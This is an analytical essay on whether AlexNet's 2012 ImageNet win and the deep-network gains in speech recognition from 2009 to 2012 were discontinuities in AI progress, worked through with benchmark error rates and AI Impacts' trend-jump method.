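# The 2012 deep learning breakthrough as a test case for surprise and discontinuity in AI progress

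## What happened between 2009 and 2012, and what would count as a discontinuity

Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. Between 2009 and 2012 it went from a minority pursuit to the leading method in speech recognition and then in image classification. The best-known event of those years came in autumn 2012, when AlexNet, a network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, won a photo-labelling contest by about ten percentage points. The episode is the stock example of an unfashionable idea that succeeded, but people who forecast AI or argue about its risks still disagree over what the win shows. Some cite it as proof that AI advances in leaps, while others see it as one step in fairly steady progress. Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions about the same event.

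### Neural networks out of favour

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many smaller functions called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and converts it into an output for the next layer. A network for handwritten digits takes the brightness of every pixel as input and outputs ten probabilities, one for each digit. The weights start at random values. Training runs examples with known answers through the network, works out whether raising or lowering each weight would bring the output closer to the right answer, and moves the weight slightly in that direction, repeating this many thousands of times. Backpropagation, which Hinton and two colleagues popularised in 1986, is an efficient way to work out the direction for every weight, from the last layer back to the first.

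In the 1990s, banks used neural networks developed by Yann LeCun, then at Bell Labs, to read cheques. The same technique did badly on larger and more complex images, and some researchers working on it moved to other projects. *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a history of the episode published by Understanding AI, opens with an AI course its author took at Princeton in autumn 2008, which left him with the impression that neural networks had become a backwater. Many people had switched to support vector machines, programs that sort items into two classes by finding the boundary with the widest margin between them.

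Support vector machines need better input than raw pixels, so researchers decided what to measure in a photograph and designed the formulas by hand. The University of Oxford's entry to the 2012 contest is an example, and its team called it a conventional pipeline in their notes for ImageNet. A program samples small patches all over the picture and describes each one with fixed formulas, one for the directions of its edges (SIFT, the most widely used) and one for its colours. It then condenses the descriptions into very long lists of numbers, known as Fisher vectors. Finally, a separate support vector machine for each category scores the lists. Only this last step uses the labels on the training photographs.

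### Speech from 2009

Speech recognition had its own established method. A hidden Markov model represented how speech sounds follow one another in time, and a Gaussian mixture model estimated how well a short slice of audio matched each possible sound. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that neural networks with a single layer between input and output had done the second job with some success around 1990, but that the gain was too small to make them a serious alternative to mixture models. The hardware and training methods of the time could not handle networks with many layers and large amounts of data.

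The GPU, a graphics chip, changed this. It contains hundreds of small processors that work at the same time, each drawing its own part of the screen in a video game. The arithmetic of training a neural network can be split among them just as easily. In 2006 Nvidia, the leading maker of GPUs, announced software that let programmers use them for work other than graphics. In 2009 Hinton's group used GPUs to train a speech network. According to Understanding AI, the quality of the results surprised Hinton, and he told a conference audience to buy Nvidia's cards.

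By November 2012, four groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM had described their successes with deep networks for speech recognition in a joint review. In it, Hinton and colleagues report that the networks did well against highly tuned mixture models on five large-vocabulary tasks, and beat the best earlier systems by a large margin on some of them. The networks replaced only the mixture model and left the hidden Markov model in place.

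The usual measure of such systems is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says the eight words "please send the red folder by noon today" and the program writes "please send a red folder noon today", one word is wrong and one is missing, so the rate is 2/8, or 25%. If the program had also added a word, the rate would be 3/8. Because added words count, a very bad transcript can score above 100%.

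### ImageNet and AlexNet

In 2007 Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Princeton and later at Stanford, set out to build a far larger collection of labelled photographs than any before it. She was hardly thinking about neural networks at the time. She and her student Jia Deng worked out that Princeton undergraduates would need more than 18 years to label the images. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, cut that to two years. The resulting collection, ImageNet, had 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories. It appeared in 2009 at a large computer vision conference, where the organisers gave it a poster but no talk.

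To draw attention to the collection, Li turned part of it into a yearly contest, the ImageNet challenge, starting in 2010. The contest used about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. All teams trained on the same photographs and were tested on the same set. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) points out that this made methods directly comparable on a larger scale than ever before. Systems that combined hand-designed features with support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011, and in both years every team got more than a quarter of the test images wrong.

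ImageNet (2012) released the training data for the third contest on 16 June, and that October Krizhevsky presented AlexNet at a conference in Florence. AlexNet is a convolutional network, in which each of the early layers consists of filters a few pixels wide that the program slides across the whole image. A filter that responds to a slanting edge can therefore detect one anywhere in the image, without separate weights for each position. Training also sets the filters, so the network takes raw pixels as input and does not need hand-designed features.

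LeCun had developed the design some twenty years earlier. AlexNet differed mainly in size. It had eight layers and 60 million adjustable weights, while a network LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000. The team reported on the results page that training took about a week on two GPUs. They also credited dropout, then a new technique, which randomly switches off neurons during training so that the network relies less on quirks of the training images.

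### The official scores

Each contest image carries one label, although a photograph labelled "strawberry" may also show an apple. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014) explains that labelling every object in over a million images would have been too expensive, so the organisers allowed each program five guesses per image. A program that answers "apple, bowl, strawberry, table, spoon" gets the strawberry picture right. The top-5 error is the share of test images for which the official label is not among the five guesses. A program that misses the label on 164 of 1,000 images has a top-5 error of 16.4%. Pure guessing would give 99.5%. The organisers also tried a stricter measure that allowed only one guess, and another that gave a smaller penalty for near misses such as the wrong breed of dog. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order.

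AlexNet's best entry in 2012 had a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, a University of Tokyo team called ISI. That gap was much larger than those further down the list, where ISI, Oxford and a joint French team, all using Fisher vectors, finished within one percentage point of each other. According to an analysis by ImageNet, AlexNet beat ISI in nearly every category, so its lead did not come from a few lucky ones.

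A trend line should use the Toronto team's 2012 error rate of 16.4% rather than its better-known 15.3%, because a trend should compare methods under equal conditions. The team trained the 16.4% entry only on the data the contest supplied, while the 15.3% entry also used outside images. Russakovsky and colleagues list 16.4% as the 2012 score in their table of results and put 15.3% in the caption, and from 2014 the contest had separate tracks for entries with outside data. Anyone who prefers 15.3% as a record of what the best system could do should compare it with the 11.2% that the 2013 winner scored with outside data, not with that winner's official 11.7%.

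Using AlexNet's entry without extra data reduces its lead over ISI from 10.9 points to 9.8. The difference is small, but it equals almost half a year of progress at the 2010 to 2011 pace. Popular accounts tend to mix results with and without extra data. For example, Understanding AI puts AlexNet's accuracy at 85 percent, ten points better than the 2011 winner's, but that AlexNet result used extra data and the 2011 winner's did not.

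### Four questions about one event

Arguments about 2012 often conflate four questions: whether a score jumped, whether the rate of progress changed, whether the result surprised experts, and whether the world changed. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

For the score and the rate, the most developed yardstick comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a set of 21 case studies by a research group that wants to know whether AI is likely to advance abruptly. It measures a discontinuity, meaning a jump above the earlier trend, in years of progress at the earlier rate:

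size in years = (progress since the last point ÷ earlier progress per year) − years since the last point

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* notes that, because of this subtraction, a discontinuity has size zero if a field stands still for a century and then makes all of that century's expected progress at once. A kink, by contrast, is a lasting change in the rate of progress, with or without a jump at the start. The table below gives four invented histories of a contest in which the best error rate falls by 2 points a year up to year 3.

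| Year | Steady | Jump only | Kink only | Jump and kink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 38% | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| 3 | 36% | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| 4 | 34% | 26% | 32% | 26% |
| 5 | 32% | 24% | 28% | 22% |
| 6 | 30% | 22% | 24% | 18% |
| 7 | 28% | 20% | 20% | 14% |

In the "jump only" column, the error falls by 10 points in year 4, then goes back to falling by 2 points a year. Year 4 has five years of progress in one, which is a discontinuity of four years. In the "kink only" column, no single year stands out much, but the rate doubles permanently. Both columns reach 20% in year 7, so somebody who saw only years 3 and 7 could not tell them apart. It is just as hard to tell in year 4 whether a jump is the start of a kink, because the second and fourth columns agree that year. AI Impacts therefore generally waits for two departures in a row before it treats a faster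 rate as the new trend. Likewise, the 2012 contest alone cannot show that the rate of progress in image recognition changed.

In real cases, progress has sped up both with and without a large jump ahead of trend. The annual gain in land speed records rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour at about the time of the first jet-propelled cars, yet AI Impacts found no record more than ten years ahead of a straight line through the whole history. A 1987 superconductor put the highest known superconducting temperature 140 years ahead of trend, and progress then sped up from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees a year.

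Whether something counts as a discontinuity depends on the metric. Nuclear weapons were some 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in their cost-effectiveness. For AlexNet, the metric is nearly always the error rate in this one contest. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* calculates a jump of 3, 4 or 6 years on that metric, depending on how the errors are scaled. The group calls a discontinuity substantial only if it is at least ten years, so AlexNet does not qualify. However, the trend rests on only two earlier contest results, the fewest the method can use. The ten-year threshold is also a convention for a collection that reaches back to the Egyptian pyramids, and four years is a long time in a field where a doctorate takes five.

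An outcome is surprising when it differs from what particular people had predicted, whether or not the metric left its trend, so a claim of surprise should name who was surprised. A forecaster who knew in year 3 that one team had built a much better program would have expected the invented jump, while one who expected progress to stop would have been surprised even by the steady column. Li, who had come to think of neural networks as outdated, reacted to AlexNet's score with disbelief. LeCun stood up after the talk in Florence and called the result proof, and he seems to have felt more vindicated than surprised.

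Whether the world changed depends on money, products and what people work on, which are only loosely linked to scores. Penicillin changed medicine, but AI Impacts found no sudden drop in American syphilis deaths when it arrived equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Change is also a matter of degree. Most entrants to the 2013 contest used deep convolutional networks, which was a large change for the research field but a very small one for anybody outside it.

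No single kind of evidence answers all four questions. Benchmark scores can reveal a jump and, after a few more years, a kink, but finding out what researchers expected requires predictions made before the result. Memoirs are weaker evidence of surprise because they were written after the outcome was known. Surveys about when human-level AI will arrive test whether experts revised their broader expectations, but someone could be astonished by a contest result without changing that date. Figures on investment and products bear only on whether the world changed, and give little evidence of whether the underlying technology moved in a jump. Records of faster chips and bigger datasets help explain the timing. They also bear on surprise, because an informed observer could have followed both trends before 2012. The image contests that GPU-trained networks had already won by then are useful for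 both purposes too, since they help date the change and other researchers could have seen the results.

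## Image-recognition scores before and after 2012

### Three, four or six years

The usual estimate of AlexNet's jump is based on the lowest top-5 error in the ImageNet challenge each year, which was 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% in 2012. A team led by NEC's American laboratory won in 2010, Xerox's European research centre won in 2011, and the 2012 figure is for the AlexNet entry that used no extra images. AI Impacts (2020) took the scores from the organisers' published results and calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate AlexNet's one-year improvement equalled.

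Measured in plain percentages, the error fell by 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011, and by 9.4 points between 2011 and 2012. At 2.4 points a year, a fall of 9.4 points would take 3.9 years. That fall took one year, so AlexNet was 2.9 years ahead of the trend, which AI Impacts rounds to 3.

The results of 4 and 6 years come from the same scores on different scales. On a logarithmic scale, equal steps represent equal percentage cuts, so a drop from 20% to 10% counts the same as one from 10% to 5%. The natural logarithm of 28.2/25.8 is 0.089, and that of 25.8/16.4 is 0.453. The 2012 step is therefore 5.1 times the earlier one, and subtracting the year that passed leaves 4.1 years. (AI Impacts used logarithms to base 2, which give the same ratio.) The reciprocal of the error rate is the number of images a program classifies per mistake, which rose from 3.55 in 2010 to 3.88 in 2011 and 6.10 in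 2012. The 2012 gain of 2.22 is 6.7 times the previous year's gain of 0.33, which puts AlexNet 5.7 years ahead after subtracting the same year.

AI Impacts considers plain percentages the least plausible of the three scales because cutting an error rate from 50% to 49% ought to be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%, although each is a drop of one point. A linear trend in percentage points also can't continue indefinitely. An error rate of 25.8% that falls 2.4 points a year reaches zero in less than eleven years.

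On the plain scale, even a program that labelled every image correctly in 2012 would have been only 25.8/2.4 − 1 = 9.75 years ahead, so no score could have met the study's ten-year threshold. To meet it, AlexNet would have needed an error of 9.7% on the logarithmic scale or 13.3% on the reciprocal one. These marks were demanding but realistic, since the best program of 2013 would have met the 13.3% mark and the best of 2014 the 9.7% mark. AlexNet missed both, and so did its entry with extra images, which was 3.4 years ahead on the plain scale, 4.9 on the logarithmic and 7.1 on the reciprocal. The study's verdict of "less than ten years" is therefore correct on all three scales.

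### A baseline of one interval

AI Impacts calls the trend before AlexNet "very short" and the shape of the curve "entirely ambiguous". The rate of improvement before AlexNet is just as doubtful, because it is based on a single year's gain. The table below holds the 2010 and 2012 scores fixed and varies only the 2011 score.

| Best error in 2011 | Gain over 2010 | Jump, plain scale | Jump, logarithm | Jump, reciprocal |
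|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27.2% (invented) | 1 point | 9.8 years | 13.0 years | 17.6 years |
| 25.8% (actual) | 2.4 points | 2.9 years | 4.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 23.2% (invented) | 5 points | 0.4 years | 0.8 years | 1.3 years |

If the error rate had fallen by 5 points in 2011, AlexNet's 16.4% would have been a further drop of 6.8 points, or about 1.4 years of progress at the 2011 rate, and hardly anybody would call that a jump. If the rate had fallen by only 1 point in 2011, the same result would have represented more than ten years of progress on two of the three scales.

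Gains of that size were quite possible, because the best score in those years depended heavily on which teams entered, and only four did in 2011. Xerox came second in 2010 with 33.6% and improved by 7.8 points to 25.8% in 2011. If NEC's team had not entered in 2010, the trend would have been 7.8 points a year and AlexNet's jump on the plain scale only 0.2 years. If Xerox had not entered in 2011, the University of Amsterdam would have won with 31.0%, and the trend would have shown scores getting worse.

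The test also changed. The organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011, when they introduced a task that required programs to draw a box around the object. They removed scenes such as "New Zealand beach" because these have no obvious outline. In 2012 they replaced another 90 categories with breeds of dog. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, the organisers' own history, argues that the scores remain comparable because the number of categories and the rough number of images stayed the same. That seems fair for a difference as large as AlexNet's, but less so for the 2.4 points on which the whole baseline depends, since changing a third of the categories could plausibly move a score by a point or two.

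The best error rate in 2012 other than AlexNet's was 26.2%, slightly worse than the best in 2011. Either the older methods had stalled or the test had become harder, possibly because of the dog breeds. If the test was harder, the official figures slightly understate AlexNet's gain.

The small number of scores is a much bigger weakness than chance in the selection of test images, which has little effect because there are 100,000 of them. Russakovsky and colleagues drew repeated random samples from the 2012 test set and recalculated each score. Their 99.9% confidence interval for AlexNet is 16.0% to 16.8%, and the interval for the runner-up extends about half a point either side of its score.

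### Other records from the same years

PASCAL VOC, a yearly image-recognition contest that began in 2005 and was still running in 2012, provides a longer record. It was the model for the ImageNet challenge. AI Impacts mentions it elsewhere as a forerunner but leaves it out of the AlexNet calculation, and there are good reasons to exclude it.

PASCAL had 20 categories, and its 2012 edition had 21,738 images, against 1.43 million in the ImageNet challenge that year. It had one category for dogs, while ImageNet had 120 breeds. The average object filled 24% of a PASCAL picture and 36% of an ImageNet one, which made PASCAL harder in that respect, because small objects are harder to recognise. A top-5 error would mean little with so few categories, since five random guesses out of 20 would include a single correct label a quarter of the time. The ImageNet organisers adopted PASCAL's measure, average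 precision, for the task of finding every object in a picture, but not for classification. Average precision combines how many of the objects a program finds with how many of its detections are correct. No formula converts an average precision on 20 categories into a top-5 error on 1,000.

PASCAL scores could still show whether the older methods had been improving steadily, in bursts, or more and more slowly. Steady improvement would make the single ImageNet interval a little easier to trust, but it would not supply the missing rate.

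The ImageNet challenge had a second task, in which a program had to name the main object and draw a box around it. The box counted as correct if the area it shared with the true box was more than half of the area the two covered together. AlexNet's team also won this task in 2012, with an error of 34.2%, almost 16 points ahead of Oxford. But Amsterdam had won in 2011 with 42.5% and did not enter the task in 2012. The gain over the 2011 score was 8.3 points, about half the lead over Oxford, so a lead over the runner-up can be a misleading measure of progress. There is no earlier trend to compare the gain with, because the task started only in 2011, with two entrants. In classification, the lead over the runner-up was 9.8 points, close to the gain of 9.4 over the previous year's best.

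### The series to 2017

AI Impacts' data for this case stop in 2012, too early to show a change in the rate of progress. Russakovsky and colleagues give the official scores up to 2014, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* lists the winning error rates for 2015 and 2017. The last row of the table therefore covers two years.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Fall in points | Fall as a share of the previous error | Images per mistake |
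|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | | | 3.5 |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% | 3.9 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% | 6.1 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% | 8.5 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% | 14.9 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 3.1 | 47% | 28.0 |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 0.7 a year | 21% a year | 44.4 |

Progress did not return to its old pace after the 2012 leap, whichever scale is used to plot the error. From 16.4% in 2012, two more years at the 2011 pace would have brought the error down to 11.6% on the plain scale, 13.7% on the logarithmic scale and 14.8% on the reciprocal scale. The best program of 2014 had an error of 6.7%.

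It is harder to say whether 2012 was also a leap beyond the new rate, because the answer depends on the measure. In proportional terms it does not look like one, since the error fell by 36.4% in 2012 and by an average of 36.1% a year over the next two years. On a logarithmic chart, the points from 2011 to 2014 lie close to a straight line, and 2012 is the first year of a steeper slope. In percentage points, the error fell by 9.4 in 2012, about twice the falls of 4.7 and 5.0 in the next two years, which were themselves about twice the old rate. On that scale, there was both a one-time jump in 2012 and a faster rate afterwards. In images per mistake, the 2012 gain was ordinary, and the curve grew much steeper later.

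The logarithmic reading is probably the best of the three, because it never takes the error below zero and gives the most even yearly progress between 2011 and 2015. This argument is somewhat circular, though, because choosing the scale on which the years after 2012 look most regular partly assumes that 2012 was regular too.

AI Impacts' own method gives a similar result when extended past 2012. It compares each new point with the average rate of progress up to the previous point. On the logarithmic scale, with the average starting in 2010, the 2013 winner was a quarter of a year ahead of trend and the 2014 winner was 0.9 years ahead, both too little to attract notice. AlexNet had already tripled the average rate, so the formula counts the start of a faster trend as a jump and the rest of it as roughly expected.

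Individual teams' results suggest that the new rate of improvement came from a method others could copy. Oxford's error fell from 27.0% in 2012 to 15.2% in 2013 and 7.3% in 2014. In 2013, nine teams did better than AlexNet's 16.4%. One was a consultancy whose entry lists only Andrew Howard, with an error of 13.6%. The test images and categories did not change between 2012 and 2014, so an easier test cannot explain the improvement.

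More effort may explain part of the steeper slope. The 2013 contest attracted 24 teams, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined, and 36 teams entered in 2014. The best of 36 attempts will tend to beat the best of six, even if the technique does not improve. AlexNet's success drew in many of these entrants, so it is difficult to separate the effect of more effort from that of better technique using the contest scores alone.

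The organisers' history includes both popular descriptions of the period. The caption to a chart of winning scores describes "a steady reduction of error every year", and the account of the entries describes 2012 as a turning point. Both are accurate, because the error fell every year, and fell much faster from 2012 onwards.

Progress slowed after 2015, but by then there was little room left for improvement. When Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the test labels by hand, they found five that were wrong. At that rate, wrong labels could account for about 0.3 percentage points of a program's error, which is negligible when the error rate is 28% but noticeable when it is 2.25%. The classification contest ended in 2017.

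### Passing human accuracy

The kink did more than the jump to determine when programs matched people at this task. There are two human benchmarks, neither very reliable. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people, made up of its researchers and a few friends, tried the task without practice. They got between 74% and 89% of the images right, with a median of 81%, or a 19% error rate. AlexNet was the first contest entry to beat that median, though the best of the five would still have beaten the 2013 winner.

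The contest organisers provided the benchmark for a trained person. One annotator, who had practised on several hundred images, had an error rate of 5.1% on 1,500 test images. A second annotator had an error rate of 12.0%. People mostly made mistakes on fine distinctions, such as between dog breeds, or because they did not realise that a suitable category existed.

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (February 2015) reported an error of 4.94% and claimed the first published result below the human figure of 5.1%. The ResNet paper, which *Introduction to Computer Vision* credits instead, appeared ten months later, in December. The February result is better described as a tie, because an error rate estimated from 1,500 images is uncertain by about one point either way and the gap was 0.16 points. ResNet's 3.57% is more clearly below the human figure. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* also warns that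 its result does not mean machine vision is better than human vision at recognising objects in general.

According to AI Impacts, image classifiers took at least 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person, and another three to reach the level of a trained person. The count starts with LeCun's 1998 network, which is a somewhat arbitrary choice.

If the error rate had kept falling at the proportional pace of 2010 to 2011, it would have gone from 25.8% to 5.1% by about 2029. With AlexNet's score in 2012 and the old pace afterwards, it would have reached 5.1% in about 2025. It actually reached that level in 2015. On these figures, the 2012 jump brought the date forward by four years, which is what a four-year discontinuity means, and the faster pace afterwards brought it forward by another ten.

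Those dates also depend on the weak baseline. With a hypothetical gain of 5 points in 2011, the jump accounts for about one year and the change of rate for about three. With a gain of 1 point, they account for about 13 and 29 years. The estimates vary widely, but the change of rate accounts for more years than the jump in both cases.

### AlexNet among 38 trends

According to the project's methodology page, AI Impacts drew its case studies largely from about ninety suggestions. These came from questions on Facebook and Quora, private messages, a cash bounty, and searches for pictures of graphs with sudden bends. The researchers chose measures that seemed likely to contain a jump and for which they could find data. They left around fifty suggestions unexamined or unfinished.

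The resulting sample is heavily weighted towards jumps. Of its 38 trends, 20 had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and 15 had one of a hundred years or more. AI Impacts treats these proportions as a loose upper bound on how common discontinuities are in similar technologies.

A large number in this method can mean very little. Columbus's second voyage comes out as a discontinuity of 1,465 years in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, because there is almost nothing before it to form a trend. To deal with such cases, a researcher judged whether each new point had clearly departed from a well-established trend, and the study calls a discontinuity robust if it had. Ten events produced a robust discontinuity of at least a century. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, a summary of the project by one of its main researchers, lists them:

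- the Pyramid of Djoser, for the height of structures
- the steamship Great Eastern, for the size of ships
- the transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, counted separately
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919
- the George Washington Bridge, for the length of its span
- the Paris Gun of the First World War, for the altitude its shells reached
- nuclear weapons, for energy per weight of explosive
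- the first intercontinental ballistic missile
- a superconductor discovered in 1987

The transatlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a sudden record. Planes had been getting faster since 1903, but they could not cross the ocean until their range reached about 1,600 miles. By then they were roughly four times as fast as the best liners, so years of gradual improvement appeared in the record for crossing speed in one day. Grace points to a related pattern in which one technology improves steadily from behind and then overtakes another. If both had been in the record all along, the best score would start rising faster when the second technology overtook the first, but it would not jump. The same thing could have happened with ImageNet, because a convolutional network that improved every year but remained behind would not have appeared in the list of winners until it won.

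Grace says that much of the data seems unreliable and that the calculations involve many judgments. She would not be surprised if closer work changed one or two of the ten events, but she would be surprised if the list gained or lost more than three. The study also offers little evidence about AI in particular, because only two of its trends, image-recognition scores and the rating of the best chess program, concern AI. The chess rating rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out. AlexNet was also about four years ahead of its trend on the logarithmic scale. The chess point is better evidence of a small jump because it departs from a trend of more than twenty years.

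The 1987 superconductor is the closest parallel to the ImageNet series. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The first one, found in 1911, had to be within 4.2 degrees of absolute zero, and researchers raised the record only slowly over the next 75 years. Physicists thought the standard theory ruled out superconductivity above roughly 30 degrees. In 1986 a ceramic reached about that level, 26 years ahead of trend by AI Impacts' measure. A related ceramic passed 90 degrees the following year, the discontinuity of 140 years, and the record stood at around 125 degrees by 1988. The new material was the first of a productive family, and Grace considers this a striking example of a technology that brings a new rate of progress more than a jump.

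ImageNet progress also sped up, but by less. The yearly gain in superconducting temperature grew about fourteenfold, while the proportional fall in ImageNet error, measured in logarithms, grew about fivefold. More importantly, the earlier record covered 75 years for superconductors but only one year for ImageNet. The superconductor therefore counts as a robust discontinuity, while AlexNet could hardly have counted as one at any score.

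Grace counts 15 trends in the study with a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. If this holds more widely, more fast progress is likely to follow a discontinuity. She describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. The group's choice of cases is another reason for caution, because people asked for examples of sudden progress would be more likely to remember a new rate that began with a spectacular record than one that began quietly.

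## Speech-recognition scores, 2009 to 2012

### The record before deep networks

Deep networks began to set records in speech recognition about three years before AlexNet. The field had a much longer series of scores than the ImageNet challenge. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had tested speech programs since the late 1980s, but it moved to harder kinds of speech over time, so no single curve covers the whole period. NIST's *Speech to Text* chart for 1988 to 2003 includes read sentences, broadcasts and conversation.

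These tasks differed greatly in difficulty. According to *Learning string edit distance*, speech recognizers in summer 1996 had a word error rate below 5% on read speech and above 45% on telephone conversation. Even two tests of the same kind of speech may not be comparable. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reported that the lowest error rate in NIST's broadcast-news test fell from 16.2% in 1997 to 13.5% in 1998. A deep network from IBM had an error rate of 17.5% on broadcast news in 2012, but it was tested on different recordings and trained on only 50 hours of data.

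The most useful long series comes from Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls in which two strangers discuss a set topic. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) gives error rates of 43% in 1995, 19.3% for Cambridge University in 2000 and 15.2% for IBM in 2004. The error rate fell by about 15% a year from 1995 to 2000 and about 6% a year from 2000 to 2004.

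After 2004 the series is nearly flat. The best system of the old kind listed in Hinton and colleagues' 2012 review had an error rate of 17.1% on the Switchboard calls in NIST's 2000 test, only 2.2 points lower than Cambridge's system twelve years earlier. Missing data may explain some of this plateau. NIST devoted its 2009 test to meetings, and *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) notes that the telephone test sets of 2002 to 2004 had gone unused for more than a decade. With fewer official tests, researchers had fewer occasions to publish record results, so the old method may have improved more than the figures show.

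### Phone recognition on TIMIT

The first deep-network results were on a much smaller problem, recognizing phones, the individual sounds of speech, rather than words. The recordings came from TIMIT, a collection of spoken sentences with only 192 in its test set. The phone error rate is calculated in the same way as the word error rate.

Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton, in *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*, gave a network eleven overlapping slices of audio at a time and trained it to identify the sound in the middle slice. A standard search program then turned its predictions into a sequence of phones. Before the main training, each layer in turn learned, without labels, to model patterns in the output of the layer below. This pretraining provided a better starting point than random weights. On a GPU, one pass through the data took about 5 minutes in pretraining and 13 in the main training.

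The best network had a phone error rate of 23.0%, a 6% relative reduction from the 24.4% of the best earlier method in the paper's comparison, which also included an earlier neural network of another type at 26.1%. The older mixture-model method could still be improved too. Hinton and colleagues report that another group made a similar gain at about the same time by applying refinements from larger speech systems to TIMIT, and they list a mixture-model system of this kind at 21.7%. Neural networks passed that result in 2010, when *Phone Recognition with the Mean-Covariance Restricted Boltzmann Machine* (Dahl, Ranzato and colleagues) reported an error rate of 20.5%.

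### From phones to telephone calls

TIMIT gains often fail to carry over to realistic speech, and carrying these over required another idea, from the older systems. A "t" sounds different depending on the sounds around it, so mixture-model systems had long divided each phone into many variants according to its neighbours. Dahl, Yu and colleagues (2011), from Toronto and Microsoft, trained a network to recognise 761 of these variants in spoken Bing search queries. *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) then applied the approach to Switchboard, with thousands of variants and 309 hours of training calls.

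Their main test used calls from NIST's 2003 evaluation. Hinton and colleagues give the results step by step:

| System, all trained on 309 hours | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Mixture model | 27.4% |
| Network with one layer between input and output | 29.4% |
| The same, with neighbouring slices of audio added | 25.7% |
| Network with seven such layers | 19.6% |
| The same, with better-aligned training labels | 18.6% |
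| The same, with about two thirds of the weights removed | 18.5% |

The one-layer network with added slices had as many weights as the seven-layer one, so the drop in error from 25.7% to 19.6% came from depth rather than size. A shallow network would have given speech laboratories little reason to abandon mixture models. Pretraining, which had helped revive interest in deep networks, lowered the Switchboard error by less than one percentage point.

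### Which old system to compare with

Seide, Li and Yu report that the network cut the error by a third, from a mixture-model system's 27.4% to 18.5%. Both systems had the same training data, processed each recording once and did not adjust for individual speakers. A laboratory that wanted the best transcript from a mixture-model system would have done much more. The strongest such system in the comparison trained on 2,000 hours of calls, adapted to each speaker, made several passes over the recordings and combined several sets of guesses. Its error was 18.6%, almost the same as the network's.

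The review by Hinton and colleagues allows the same comparison on some of its other tasks. Error rates are per word, except for Bing, where they are per sentence.

| Task (hours of training data) | Deep network | Old method, same data | Old method, more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, 2003 test (309) | 18.5% | 27.4% | 18.6% (2,000 hours) |
| Switchboard, 2000 test (309) | 16.1% | 23.6% | 17.1% (2,000 hours) |
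| Broadcast news (50) | 17.5% | 18.8% | 16.0% (430 hours) |
| Bing voice search (24) | 30.4% | 36.2% | |
| YouTube (1,400) | 47.6% | 52.3% | |
| Google Voice Input (5,870) | 12.3% | | 16.0% (far more) |

With equal data, the networks cut the error by between 7% and 32%. The smallest gain was on broadcast news, where IBM's mixture model already had speaker adaptation and other refinements. That model did better when trained on 430 hours of speech than the network did when trained on 50. Google's result is the strongest in the table because its network beat the company's best mixture-model system by 23% with less data. Even with equal data, the measured gain depends on how well the mixture model was tuned. For Bing, Dahl and colleagues report a 16.0% cut against a mixture model trained specifically to reduce recognition errors and a 23.2% cut against one with simpler training.

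The table below shows how the choice of baseline on the 2000 Switchboard test translates into years of earlier progress. It uses a logarithmic scale, as one version of the AlexNet calculation does. The last row assumes that 17.1% was the best the old method could do in 2011.

| Earlier rate of progress | Gain over the old method with the same data | Gain over the old method with 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
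| 1995 to 2000 (15% a year) | 2.4 years | 0.4 years |
| 2000 to 2004 (6% a year) | 6.4 years | 1.0 year |
| 2000 to 2011 (1% a year) | 35 years | 5.5 years |

Only the right-hand column can show a discontinuity, because 23.6% was not the lowest error rate achieved in 2011. The 35-year figure comes from dividing the improvement over a deliberately simple system by the slow rate of progress of elaborate ones. The right-hand figures are upper limits, because the method calls for subtracting the time since the previous record. None of them reaches the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity.

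There may have been no new record in 2011, because IBM's 15.2% error in 2004 was already lower than the network's 16.1%. IBM's figure presumably came from the 2004 test recordings. Those were probably harder than the 2000 calls, since an IBM network from the 2017 paper had an error of 11.0% on the 2004 recordings and 8.0% on the 2000 calls.

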